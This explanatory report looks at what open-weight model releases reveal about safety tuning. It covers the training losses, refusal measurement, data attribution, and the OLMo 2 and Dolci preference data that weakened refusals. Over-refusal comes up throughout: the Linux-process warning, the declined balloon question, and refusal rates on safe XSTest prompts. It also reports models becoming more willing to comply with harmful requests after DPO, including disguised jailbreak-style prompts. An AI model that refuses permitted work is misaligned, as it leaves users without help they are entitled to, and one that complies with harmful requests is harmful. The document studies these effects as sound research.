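# What open-weight releases reveal about safety tuning, and what stays undisclosed

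## What an open-weight release contains and how safety tuning works

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the text so far and the model's weights. The weights, also called parameters, are billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. Many companies that sell access to a chatbot keep its weights on their own servers, but others publish them. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, whether or not the release includes anything else. Anyone with the weights can run the model, train it further and inspect the numbers it computes as it runs.

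Most chat models decline some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. They learn this through safety tuning, the part of training meant to make a model decline harmful requests or handle them safely. Developers usually keep the tuning examples and procedure private even when they release the weights, so outsiders have to infer what they can about the training from the model itself.

### What is in the download

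OpenAI released *gpt-oss-120b* in August 2025. The model's download page lists 196 GB of files. About 65 GB of that is the weights in their main format, and two other folders take up nearly all the rest.

| File | Size | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen "safetensors" files | about 65 GB | the weights |
| config.json | 2 kB | the architecture: how many layers, how wide, how they connect |
| tokenizer.json | 28 MB | the vocabulary and the rules for cutting text into tokens |
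| chat_template.jinja | 17 kB | the rules for turning a conversation into one string of text |
| README.md | 7 kB | the model card, a description for users |
| LICENSE and USAGE_POLICY | 11 kB and 201 bytes | the Apache 2.0 licence and a short usage policy |

The chat template is the least obvious item in the release, but it matters a good deal for refusal. A language model only continues a string, so the string needs markers to show which part came from the user and where the assistant's answer begins. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this kind of training, explains that the template adds these markers as special tokens and that every later stage of training relies on the same format. The template also has a slot for a system message, which carries standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. OpenAI's repository records a change to the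 template in a separate commit, so two laboratories can test identical weights but feed the model different text by using different versions of the template.

Model cards vary a lot. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) accompanies an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling*, a post on a programmer's weblog, that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. He found "almost nothing of interest" in the training-data documentation it links to.

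A typical release leaves out the pretraining text, the example conversations and preference labels from later training, the training code, and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). It also leaves out any reward models, separate networks that score answers during training, and the written instructions that human annotators used to decide which answers to prefer. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry links to the weights, but has no link under its headings for base-model data, end-user-model data or training code. Lambert notes that chat services often run additional filter models over prompts and answers. These filters stay on the developer's servers, so a person who runs the weights at home has a different system from the one the developer's customers use.

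OpenAI calls gpt-oss "open-weight" to indicate that its trained weights are public. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints; the main example is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) divides releases into three classes according to which of seventeen components they include. The lowest class requires the architecture, the final weights and some documentation, all under open licences. The middle class adds code for training and evaluation, and the top class adds the datasets and intermediate checkpoints. According to the framework, a lowest-class release lacks the transparency needed to confirm all of the producer's claims. Even the top class has no separate entry for reward models or annotators' instructions, where a developer's safety policy is most likely to be written down.

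### The stages of training

Pretraining starts from random weights. The training program runs the model on trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, and adjusts the weights to make each next token more probable. The result is the base model. In Lambert's example, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with more questions about capitals, since lists of questions are common on the web.

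Late in pretraining, many developers switch to a smaller, selected set of mathematics, code and question-answering data, a stage known as midtraining. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the main run and 100 billion for midtraining. They included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the model for later training, so a "base" model may already have been trained on plenty of text that resembles an assistant's responses.

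Everything after that is post-training, and it is comparatively short. Of the roughly 56 days that the larger Olmo 3 model took, about nine went to post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The training program lowers this quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

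Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of examples, each a prompt $x$ with a model answer $y$ of $T$ tokens. $P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer's $t$-th token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the examples, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training acts most strongly on the tokens to which the model gives low probabilities. Pretraining uses the same loss, but fine-tuning leaves out the prompt's tokens because the model has to learn to answer users rather than predict what they write.

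Safety examples usually first enter training at this stage, as harmful requests paired with refusals. The formula is the same for a refusal as for any other response, such as a recipe, so only the content of some of the examples makes this stage "safety tuning".

Next comes training on preferences, often by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave its loss as

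$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average now runs over triples: a prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. The model in training gives the whole answer $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood after SFT, gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Their ratio $\rho(y)$ is above 1 if the answer is more likely under the model in training than under the reference, and below 1 if it is less likely. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference.

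At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and each pair contributes $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight. In a safety pair, the prompt is a harmful request, the preferred answer declines and the rejected one complies. For a harmless request that sounds alarming, the developer can instead mark the answer that complies as preferred and the one that declines as rejected.

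The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, though, so it can go down while both become less probable, if the rejected one drops faster. Lambert describes a variant that adds an SFT-like term to keep the preferred answer's own probability high.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, a scoring function rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the version that uses human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to raise

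$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\!\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ drawn from the prompt set $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from exactly this objective. Its best solution has a closed form, and solving that form for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The extra term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. DPO can therefore learn from the comparisons without a reward model.

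RL shapes safety behaviour through the reward model's scores. If annotators prefer responses that refuse a certain kind of request, the reward model learns to score those refusals highly, and training on its scores then adjusts the language model's weights to make such refusals more likely.

SFT, then DPO, then RL is a common order, but not a universal one. The Tülu 3 recipe follows it, with about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts for RL on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek's R1 alternated between fine-tuning and RL. Several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one by training a single student model to learn from all of them. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Such a pipeline may have no single step that can be called "the safety stage".

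### Counting refusals

A refusal is an answer that declines the request, and a model's refusal rate is the share of prompts in a set that it declines. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. Lambert reproduces a well-known case from 2023, the time of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, in which a user asked how to kill a Linux process and got a warning against harming "Linux processes or any other living being". He adds that such failures came from the deployment, including the system prompt, as well as from training. XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, consists largely of safe questions that contain alarming words.

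The simplest way to count refusals is to search each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared this method, using a list of 31 phrases, with the judgments of two human annotators on 200 answers from 32 models. Of the answers the method flagged, 93% were real refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 real refusals, mostly ones in indirect language. On that sample, phrase matching would have given a refusal rate of about 29%, when the true figure was 47%. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, matched the human verdict on 94% of answers.

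The gap is smaller on other material. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with human consensus on 90.0% of answers to XSTest prompts, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a classifier built to detect refusals. That comparison covers only answers on which the annotators agreed, so it leaves out the hard cases.

Errors of this kind matter most when they differ between the models being compared. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured over-refusal in several versions of Google's Gemma, using both phrase matching and the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3. The classifier usually gave a lower rate than phrase matching for the fine-tuned versions, but a higher one for the base model (3.2% against 0.4%). This is consistent with the base model not having learned the stock refusal phrases yet. Using phrase matching to show that fine-tuning created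 refusals therefore overstates the effect somewhat, because part of what fine-tuning taught was the wording.

Human labels are the standard for checking all of these measurements, but they are also unreliable in places. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two annotators agreed on 97% of outright refusals but only 49% of partial ones, where the model gives some of what the user wanted. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) addresses part of the problem by labelling explicit and implicit non-compliance separately. Its automatic judge matched human labels for 95 of 100 answers on the basic question of whether the model complied.

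A model's answers to the same prompt can also vary randomly. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received at least one verdict that differed from the others. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. The share of prompts with differing verdicts also depended on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 32% with one judge and 27% with another. Differences between samples partly cancel in an average over hundreds of prompts, so they affect claims about a particular prompt more than an overall refusal rate. A biased judge's errors lean the same way, so adding more prompts won't remove them.

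### What "determined by the data" can mean

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that every model carries the assumptions of the people who trained it, and that open weights make their choices "inspectable and revisable". The choices are plainly revisable, since anyone can train the model further, but it is much less clear whether they are inspectable.

A model's finished weights depend on the data, the training procedure, the architecture, and chance, which includes the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The data can affect behaviour only through the weights, so it makes little sense, taken literally, to ask whether a model's refusals are determined by its data rather than its weights. Once the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings are fixed, the training data has no further influence on what the model writes.

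Someone asking how safety tuning shaped a model might mean either of two questions. The first is whether the model would refuse different requests if the developer had trained it on different data. Answering that requires training more than once, changing one ingredient and comparing the results, with enough repeat runs to tell the effect from chance. This takes access to the data and code, or at least a base model to fine-tune. The second question is what someone can learn about the training data and procedure from the finished weights alone. Answering that requires studying the weights and the model's internal computations, but no retraining.

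Neither a model's refusal rate nor the computation behind its refusals necessarily shows how it was trained. Suppose a developer adds 10,000 refusals to the supervised fine-tuning data and the refusal rate on a test set rises from 60% to 90%. The added data caused the rise, but a different 10,000 refusals might have had much the same effect, in which case the refusal rate can't show which set the developer used. Similarly, a researcher may locate the computation inside a model that leads to a refusal without knowing whether pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or preference training produced it.

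## How safety examples teach a model to refuse

To test what safety examples teach a model, researchers have to retrain it on altered data. Fully open releases let them do this with realistic data, and much of the direct evidence comes from two projects by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Tülu 3 is a recipe for post-training existing base models such as Llama 3.1. Olmo 3 is a family of models that Ai2 trained from scratch, with a post-training dataset called Dolci.

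### What the safety data contains

Both recipes draw safety examples from three public collections. WildJailbreak has more than 262,000 prompt-response pairs, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a safety classifier. WildGuardMix has about 92,000 examples, according to *GuardTrace-VL* (2025). The third, CoCoNot, also covers requests that a model should decline for reasons other than harm, such as questions that rest on a false assumption. A recipe may use only part of each collection.

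A language model wrote some of the prompts in WildGuardMix, including plain requests and prompts meant to look like attacks on a model's safeguards. The rest come from logs of real conversations and from human writers. Every example has labels for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

*WildGuard* (2024), the paper behind the collection, reports that the 9,491 human-written prompts all come from earlier public datasets. About three quarters are harmless, including 6,000 ordinary requests from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness. GPT-4 assigned the harmfulness labels for these prompts, although *GuardTrace-VL* describes the whole collection as human-annotated. A developer who relies on such labels is partly training on GPT-4's judgment of what is harmful.

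The harmless prompts are meant to limit over-refusal. If every training prompt with the word "kill" came with a refusal, the model could lower its loss by linking refusal to the word and ignoring the rest of the request. When harmless prompts with the same vocabulary are paired with answers, that shortcut raises the loss. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests for the same reason, and researchers also use them to test whether a model still answers safe questions.

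Language models also wrote many of the answers. Dolci has separate sets for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and Ettinger and colleagues say the SFT set for their reasoning models includes synthetic answers with long reasoning traces. For OLMo 2, the previous generation, a pool of 20 language models wrote the answers in the preference data. A refusal in such data may therefore reflect the safety tuning of the model that wrote it, as well as any decision by Ai2.

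### How the form of the answer affects over-refusal

A typical refusal in a training set combines a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", with an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what each part teaches. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts with safe answers, varying only the form of the safe answers. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrote those answers with as few wording changes as possible.

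The table gives the share of prompts that Llama 3.1 8B complied with after each kind of training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, so low numbers are better. The other two sets contain harmless requests that sound alarming, so high numbers are better.

| Form of the safe answers in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest (safe part) | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
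| Stock refusal, then explanation | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Explanation only, in general terms | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Explanation only, naming the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the stock refusal sentence from the training examples and leaving only the explanation raised compliance with the safe XSTest prompts from 39% to 71%. The model trained on full refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained on explanations alone gave instructions. Explanations that named the requested action ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") worked better than those that referred to "this kind of behavior". Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

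To test why the opening sentence matters so much, Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with refusal, in front of every explanation. Compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with the real refusal sentence. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from having any fixed opening. When they replaced the single refusal sentence with 15 different versions, compliance recovered to 55%.

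In another test, they added the stock sentence only to training answers for prompts that contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. The model trained with refusals on "shoot" prompts answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, compared with 88% to 90% for models trained with refusals on other words. The effect was weaker for "money". Compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, and to 42% when another word was chosen. Each word had only 50 test questions, so the gap between 36% and 42% is three answers.

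Removing the stock sentence made the models slightly less safe. Compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral, though the two forms of training performed almost equally on four benchmarks of adversarial prompts. The experiments used small fine-tuning sets, and a developer with hundreds of thousands of safety examples might see a different trade-off.

Phrase matching could miss many refusals from a model trained only on explanations, because such a model can decline a request only by saying that the request is illegal and dangerous.

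### Finding the examples responsible for a behaviour

Kim and Kim chose their safety examples in advance. A researcher who starts with a finished dataset of millions of examples must instead work out which ones produced a particular behaviour. Data attribution methods score every training example by its estimated contribution to that behaviour. Researchers can then test the scores by removing the top-ranked examples and training again.

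Rosser and Lee compared several of these methods in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research:

- **Language-model judge.** Another model reads each training document and rates how strongly it might encourage the behaviour.
- **Probe.** A simple classifier learns to separate answers that show the behaviour from answers that don't, using the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). Its score for a training document depends on where the document's average activations fall.
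- **Activation shift.** Fine-tuning changes a model's activations on every text. This method checks whether the change on a training document points in the same direction as the change on prompts that bring out the behaviour.
- **Gradients.** A method named EK-FAC estimates how the weights would differ without a given document, and from that how the behaviour would differ.

Checking these methods requires a dataset in which the responsible examples are already known. In real corpora they are unknown, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out, so researchers usually plant some. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice into 6,000 harmless conversations. After training on the mixture, a model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They then used each method to choose 6,000 documents to remove. Removing documents at random lowered the rate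 to 13.9%, compared with 12.2% for EK-FAC, 6.1% for activation shifts, 2.7% for the probe and zero for the judge. The judge had correctly picked out 97% of the bad documents.

After the methods worked on planted data, they tried them on real data. Full post-training was too expensive to repeat many times, so they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on the midtrained Olmo 3 7B. They trained on about 25,000 documents, or 1% of the fine-tuning data for the model's reasoning version. They picked seven behaviours that were more common after this training, including using bold formatting, giving both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of documents, trained again from the same starting point, and asked the new model 100 test questions.

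For most behaviours, removing the top-ranked documents worked no better than removing the same number at random. For example, only about 0.2% of the documents tell someone that their feelings or concerns are valid. The researchers removed fifty times that many, chosen for their apparent influence on this behaviour, and the model still told people this just as often.

Refusal was the main exception. Removing the documents that the probe or the judge ranked highest clearly reduced it. When the researchers trained a model on coding problems alone, most of the other habits still appeared, but refusal did not increase. Adding the top-ranked quarter of documents to the coding data brought refusal back. The post mentions no control that added the same number of random documents, so the increase could partly come from adding ordinary conversations to a dataset of code. Still, the two results together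 are good evidence that a limited and identifiable set of examples teaches this model to refuse.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the other habits already exist in the midtrained model as parts of an assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant answers brings them out. To test this, they cut off a fine-tuned model's response just before a behaviour appeared and let the midtrained model continue it. It often produced the same behaviour, but not when that behaviour was refusal or validating feelings. Filtering worked well only on refusal, so a behaviour such as validating feelings can apparently be new in fine-tuning and still be hard to remove by filtering.

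One reader of the post challenged the bold-formatting result after a quick replication with Claude, in which removing bold type from the right documents did help. The starting model's rate of bold use was 69% in the replication and 29% in the original experiment, perhaps because the questions differed. Another reader pointed out that Olmo's midtraining data resembles its fine-tuning data, so deleting an example from the second stage may leave similar ones in the first. The researchers agreed, and had already repeated part of the experiment on a checkpoint from before midtraining. Filtering worked somewhat better there, but they tested only two behaviours, neither of them refusal. They also accepted that their results do not apply to filtering pretraining data.

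The small number of training examples also matters. The lightly tuned model gave a usable assistant answer to 49% of the test questions, compared with 98% for Ai2's fine-tuned version. Refusal might be harder to filter out of a model trained on a hundred times as many examples.

### How preference data can undo refusal

Preference training usually begins with a model that already declines most harmful requests. The training strengthens or weakens that behaviour depending on which answer in each pair is labelled "preferred".

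Take a model that has only two possible answers to a certain harmful request. After SFT it refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. The preference data contains this request, with the complying answer marked as preferred. In the DPO loss from the previous section, $y_w$ is then the complying answer and $y_l$ the refusal. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss changes as follows while the model shifts from refusing to complying:

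| Probability of complying | $\rho(y_w)$ | $\rho(y_l)$ | $\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (start) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.220 | 0.589 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.439 | 0.497 |

In the second row, the complying answer is five times as likely as it was at the start (0.5/0.1), and the refusal is a little over half as likely (0.5/0.9). The difference between the logarithms of these ratios is 2.197, which $\beta$ scales down to 0.220, and $-\log\sigma(0.220)$ is 0.589. By the last row the model complies nine times out of ten, and training would still push it further because the loss can keep falling. The formula contains nothing about harm, so swapping the labels would make the same calculation train the model to refuse more.

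A real dataset has many pairs on similar requests, and they may disagree. Suppose that a share $q$ of them prefer compliance and the rest prefer refusal. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives the probability of complying, $p$, at which the loss is lowest:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before preference training, 0.1 in this example. If the pairs are evenly split, the last term is zero and $p$ stays at 0.1. If 55% of them prefer compliance, $p$ rises to about 0.45, and at 60% it reaches about 0.86. A small $\beta$ lets the model move far from its starting point, so even a slight imbalance in the labels can have a large effect. Real models have many more than two possible answers, and developers stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum, often after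 a single pass through the data. The example still shows which way the labels push the model, and why a dataset can weaken refusal even if nearly half of the relevant pairs support it.

Labels that favour compliance can arise without anyone intending it. Ettinger and colleagues built Dolci's preference data partly with Delta Learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and prefers the stronger model's. This rule is sensible for mathematics, but if the stronger model complies with a harmful request and the weaker one refuses, it prefers the compliant answer, as in the pair in the table.

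### A regression in OLMo 2

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, traced a case of this kind in OLMo 2 7B in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). Its researchers Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri noticed that the model declined a class of harmful requests after SFT but often complied with them after DPO. They could look for the cause because Ai2 had published both checkpoints and all 378,000 preference pairs.

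They began with 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently. For each prompt, they ran both checkpoints' answers through the SFT checkpoint, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of these differences is a direction that represents the change from refusing to complying. For every preference pair, they then subtracted the rejected answer's average from the preferred answer's, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched this direction.

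In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful prompt and the rejected answer refused. Xiao and Aranguri changed the dataset in three ways, retrained from the SFT checkpoint each time, and measured the behaviour on 120 other prompts:

- Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%.
- Keeping those pairs but switching the preferred and rejected labels reduced them by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics.
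- Removing the data from the four worst of the 20 models that had written the answers reduced them by 84%, with no loss in mathematics.

Switching the labels worked better than deleting the pairs, as expected from the loss formula, because switching also adds a push towards refusal instead of only removing the push towards compliance. The probe cost about $30 to run over the full dataset, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language-model judge. The probe gave the largest reduction at 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when the researchers removed only a few.

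The five highest-ranked pairs contain requests for crude comedy, sexual fiction, or a poem mocking a public figure's looks, which don't seem like dangerous training data. The labeller, whether human or automated, may have preferred the complying answers for their lively writing, but training on them contributed to compliance with other kinds of harmful request. At the bottom of the ranking, where the preferred answer refuses, one pair rewarded a model for declining to write a sarcastic review of a children's television show. The data contains both kinds of label, as in the mixed example above, and some of those that favour refusal teach over-refusal.

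### The regression in Dolci and its repair

Olmo 3's preference data has a similar problem. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a preference dataset would teach before training on it in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a larger study from Goodfire. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept such as an apology or a table. They compared the features of preferred and rejected answers across Dolci to predict which concepts DPO would make more or less common, then ran DPO to check. For groups of features across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). For predictions tied to one type of prompt, the figure was 58%.

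One prediction was a loss of refusals. Dolci has about 260,000 preference pairs. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes pairs in which the preferred answer accepts a fictional framing for a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses.

Bhalla and colleagues measured the damage by testing four models before and after DPO. Three were trained on Dolci's preference data, and the fourth, Tülu 3 70B, on the data from its own recipe. Each table cell gives the average rate of harmful responses across several safety benchmarks, then the share of safe WildJailbreak requests that the model answered.

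| Model | After SFT | After DPO | DPO without 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 89% | 21.7% / 99% | 15.6% / 96% | 4.0% / 84% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 90% | 13.2% / 98% | 5.8% / 93% | 1.4% / 80% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 98% | 3.4% / 96% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88% | 19.7% / 98% | 5.0% / 94% | 0.3% / 86% |

DPO made every model more likely to give harmful responses, with increases ranging from small in Olmo 3 7B to more than twofold in Tülu 3 70B. It also made every model better at answering safe requests and raised scores on reasoning and mathematics. The increase in harmful responses could therefore be part of a general shift towards compliance, but the repairs show that much of that increase was avoidable.

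As a first repair, the researchers deleted the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer looked most like a refusal compared with the preferred one. To find these pairs, they identified a refusal direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in the SFT checkpoint's activations, and scored every answer by how far its activations lay along it. After DPO on the remaining pairs, all four models gave fewer harmful responses than they had after SFT (only barely fewer in Llama 3.1 8B) and still answered more safe requests. Olmo 3 7B also kept its gain in general accuracy, which rose from 54% after SFT to 63% after DPO, with or without the filtering.

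The second repair, reward shaping, kept all the pairs but changed how much each one counted. It added a term to the DPO loss for each pair:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\Delta_\theta+\lambda\,(s^{+}-s^{-})\bigr)$$

The term $\beta\Delta_\theta$ is the same difference of log ratios as in ordinary DPO, $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ are the standardized refusal scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ is a negative number. If $\lambda=-2$ and the preferred answer complies, so that $s^{+}-s^{-}=-1$, the added term is $+2$ and the loss at the first step is 0.13 instead of the usual 0.69. The pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma$ of minus the quantity in the brackets, so it drops from 0.5 to 0.12. For a pair that prefers refusal by the same amount, the added term is $-2$ and the weight rises to 0.88. Reward shaping therefore shifts weight from examples that teach compliance to examples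 that teach refusal.

Reward shaping adds a term that favours refusals whether or not they are appropriate. This explains how it could cut harmful responses far below their level after SFT, which deleting data can't do as easily. It also explains why Olmo 3 7B with reward shaping answered only 80% of safe requests, compared with 98% after ordinary DPO. For most uses, the filtered data looks like the better compromise.

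The results for the two smaller models are somewhat flattering, because the researchers tried several settings and reported the best one. For the two larger models, they tried only one setting of each of these repairs, and the pattern still held. All the figures come from models tested straight after DPO, so they show what the preference data did to refusal. Ai2's released versions of Olmo 3 then went through reinforcement learning and may behave differently.

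Other unwanted habits were much harder to repair. DPO on Dolci raised the number of invented web links in answers about sensitive topics from 37 to 412, and deleting 9,732 pairs with links in the preferred answer only reduced it to 354. Ordinary DPO also raised benchmark recognition from 8% to 25%, and recognition was still 28% after deleting pairs that seemed to teach it. Rosser and Lee had found the same contrast in supervised fine-tuning, with a different model checkpoint and different ways of choosing documents. Refusal seems to depend unusually heavily on particular examples in both stages of training. A developer's choice of safety data therefore probably matters more for refusal than a similar choice does for an assistant's tone or formatting.

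### What these experiments needed besides the final weights

Tülu 3's harmful response rate was 7.4% before DPO and 19.7% after it, so the model had learned to refuse many of these requests and then became less likely to refuse them. Someone who had downloaded only the finished model after DPO could have measured the 19.7% rate but would not have known that it had been lower.

Both Goodfire studies needed the checkpoint from before DPO for more than the comparison. They used its activations to score the preference pairs and started every retraining run from it. They also needed the pairs themselves, because an attribution method can only rank examples that a researcher has. In an Ai2 (2026) article about the Dolci work, Leon Bergen of Goodfire says that "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect, since the team could change one part and compare the result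 with Ai2's official checkpoints.

Kim and Kim used base models with undisclosed training data, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and supplied their own safety examples. Anyone with an open-weight base model can run a similar experiment to learn how a certain kind of training answer changes the model. The result doesn't show which kind of answer Meta or Mistral used to tune their own chat models.

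## How the training method and the architecture shape refusal

The experiments described so far changed a model's safety examples and mostly kept the training method the same. Other studies vary the method while keeping the examples as constant as they can. Architecture may also cause differences in refusal, but it is much harder to test because changing it usually means training a new model from the start.

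### Three methods on three models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with three methods. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 16,000 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset with both safe and unsafe answers. The second, reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT), began the training answers with reasoning, written by GPT-4o, about whether the request was harmful.

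The third method was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines imitation and preference training in a single stage. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

As in DPO, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the answer's tokens, which makes long and short answers comparable. The constant $\lambda$, 0.1 in these runs, sets the weight of the comparison.

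Suppose $P$ is 0.6 for the preferred answer, a refusal, and 0.7 for an answer that complies. The odds are 1.5 and 2.33, and the comparison term is 0.94 before multiplying by $\lambda$. If training moves the two values to 0.7 and 0.5, the comparison term falls to 0.36, and the imitation term falls from 0.51 to 0.36 per token. ORPO needs no frozen reference copy of the model. Its imitation term also keeps pushing up the preferred answer's probability, which the DPO loss alone doesn't guarantee.

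The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to harmful prompts and how often it refused safe ones. Lower is better in every column. WildJailbreak's 2,000 prompts disguise harmful requests, while the 420 StrongREJECT prompts include both direct and disguised ones. LlamaGuard-3 identified harmful answers, and phrase matching identified refusals.

| Model and method | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Refusals of safe XSTest prompts |
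|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Ra-SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, before fine-tuning | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Ra-SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, before fine-tuning | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
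| Ra-SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

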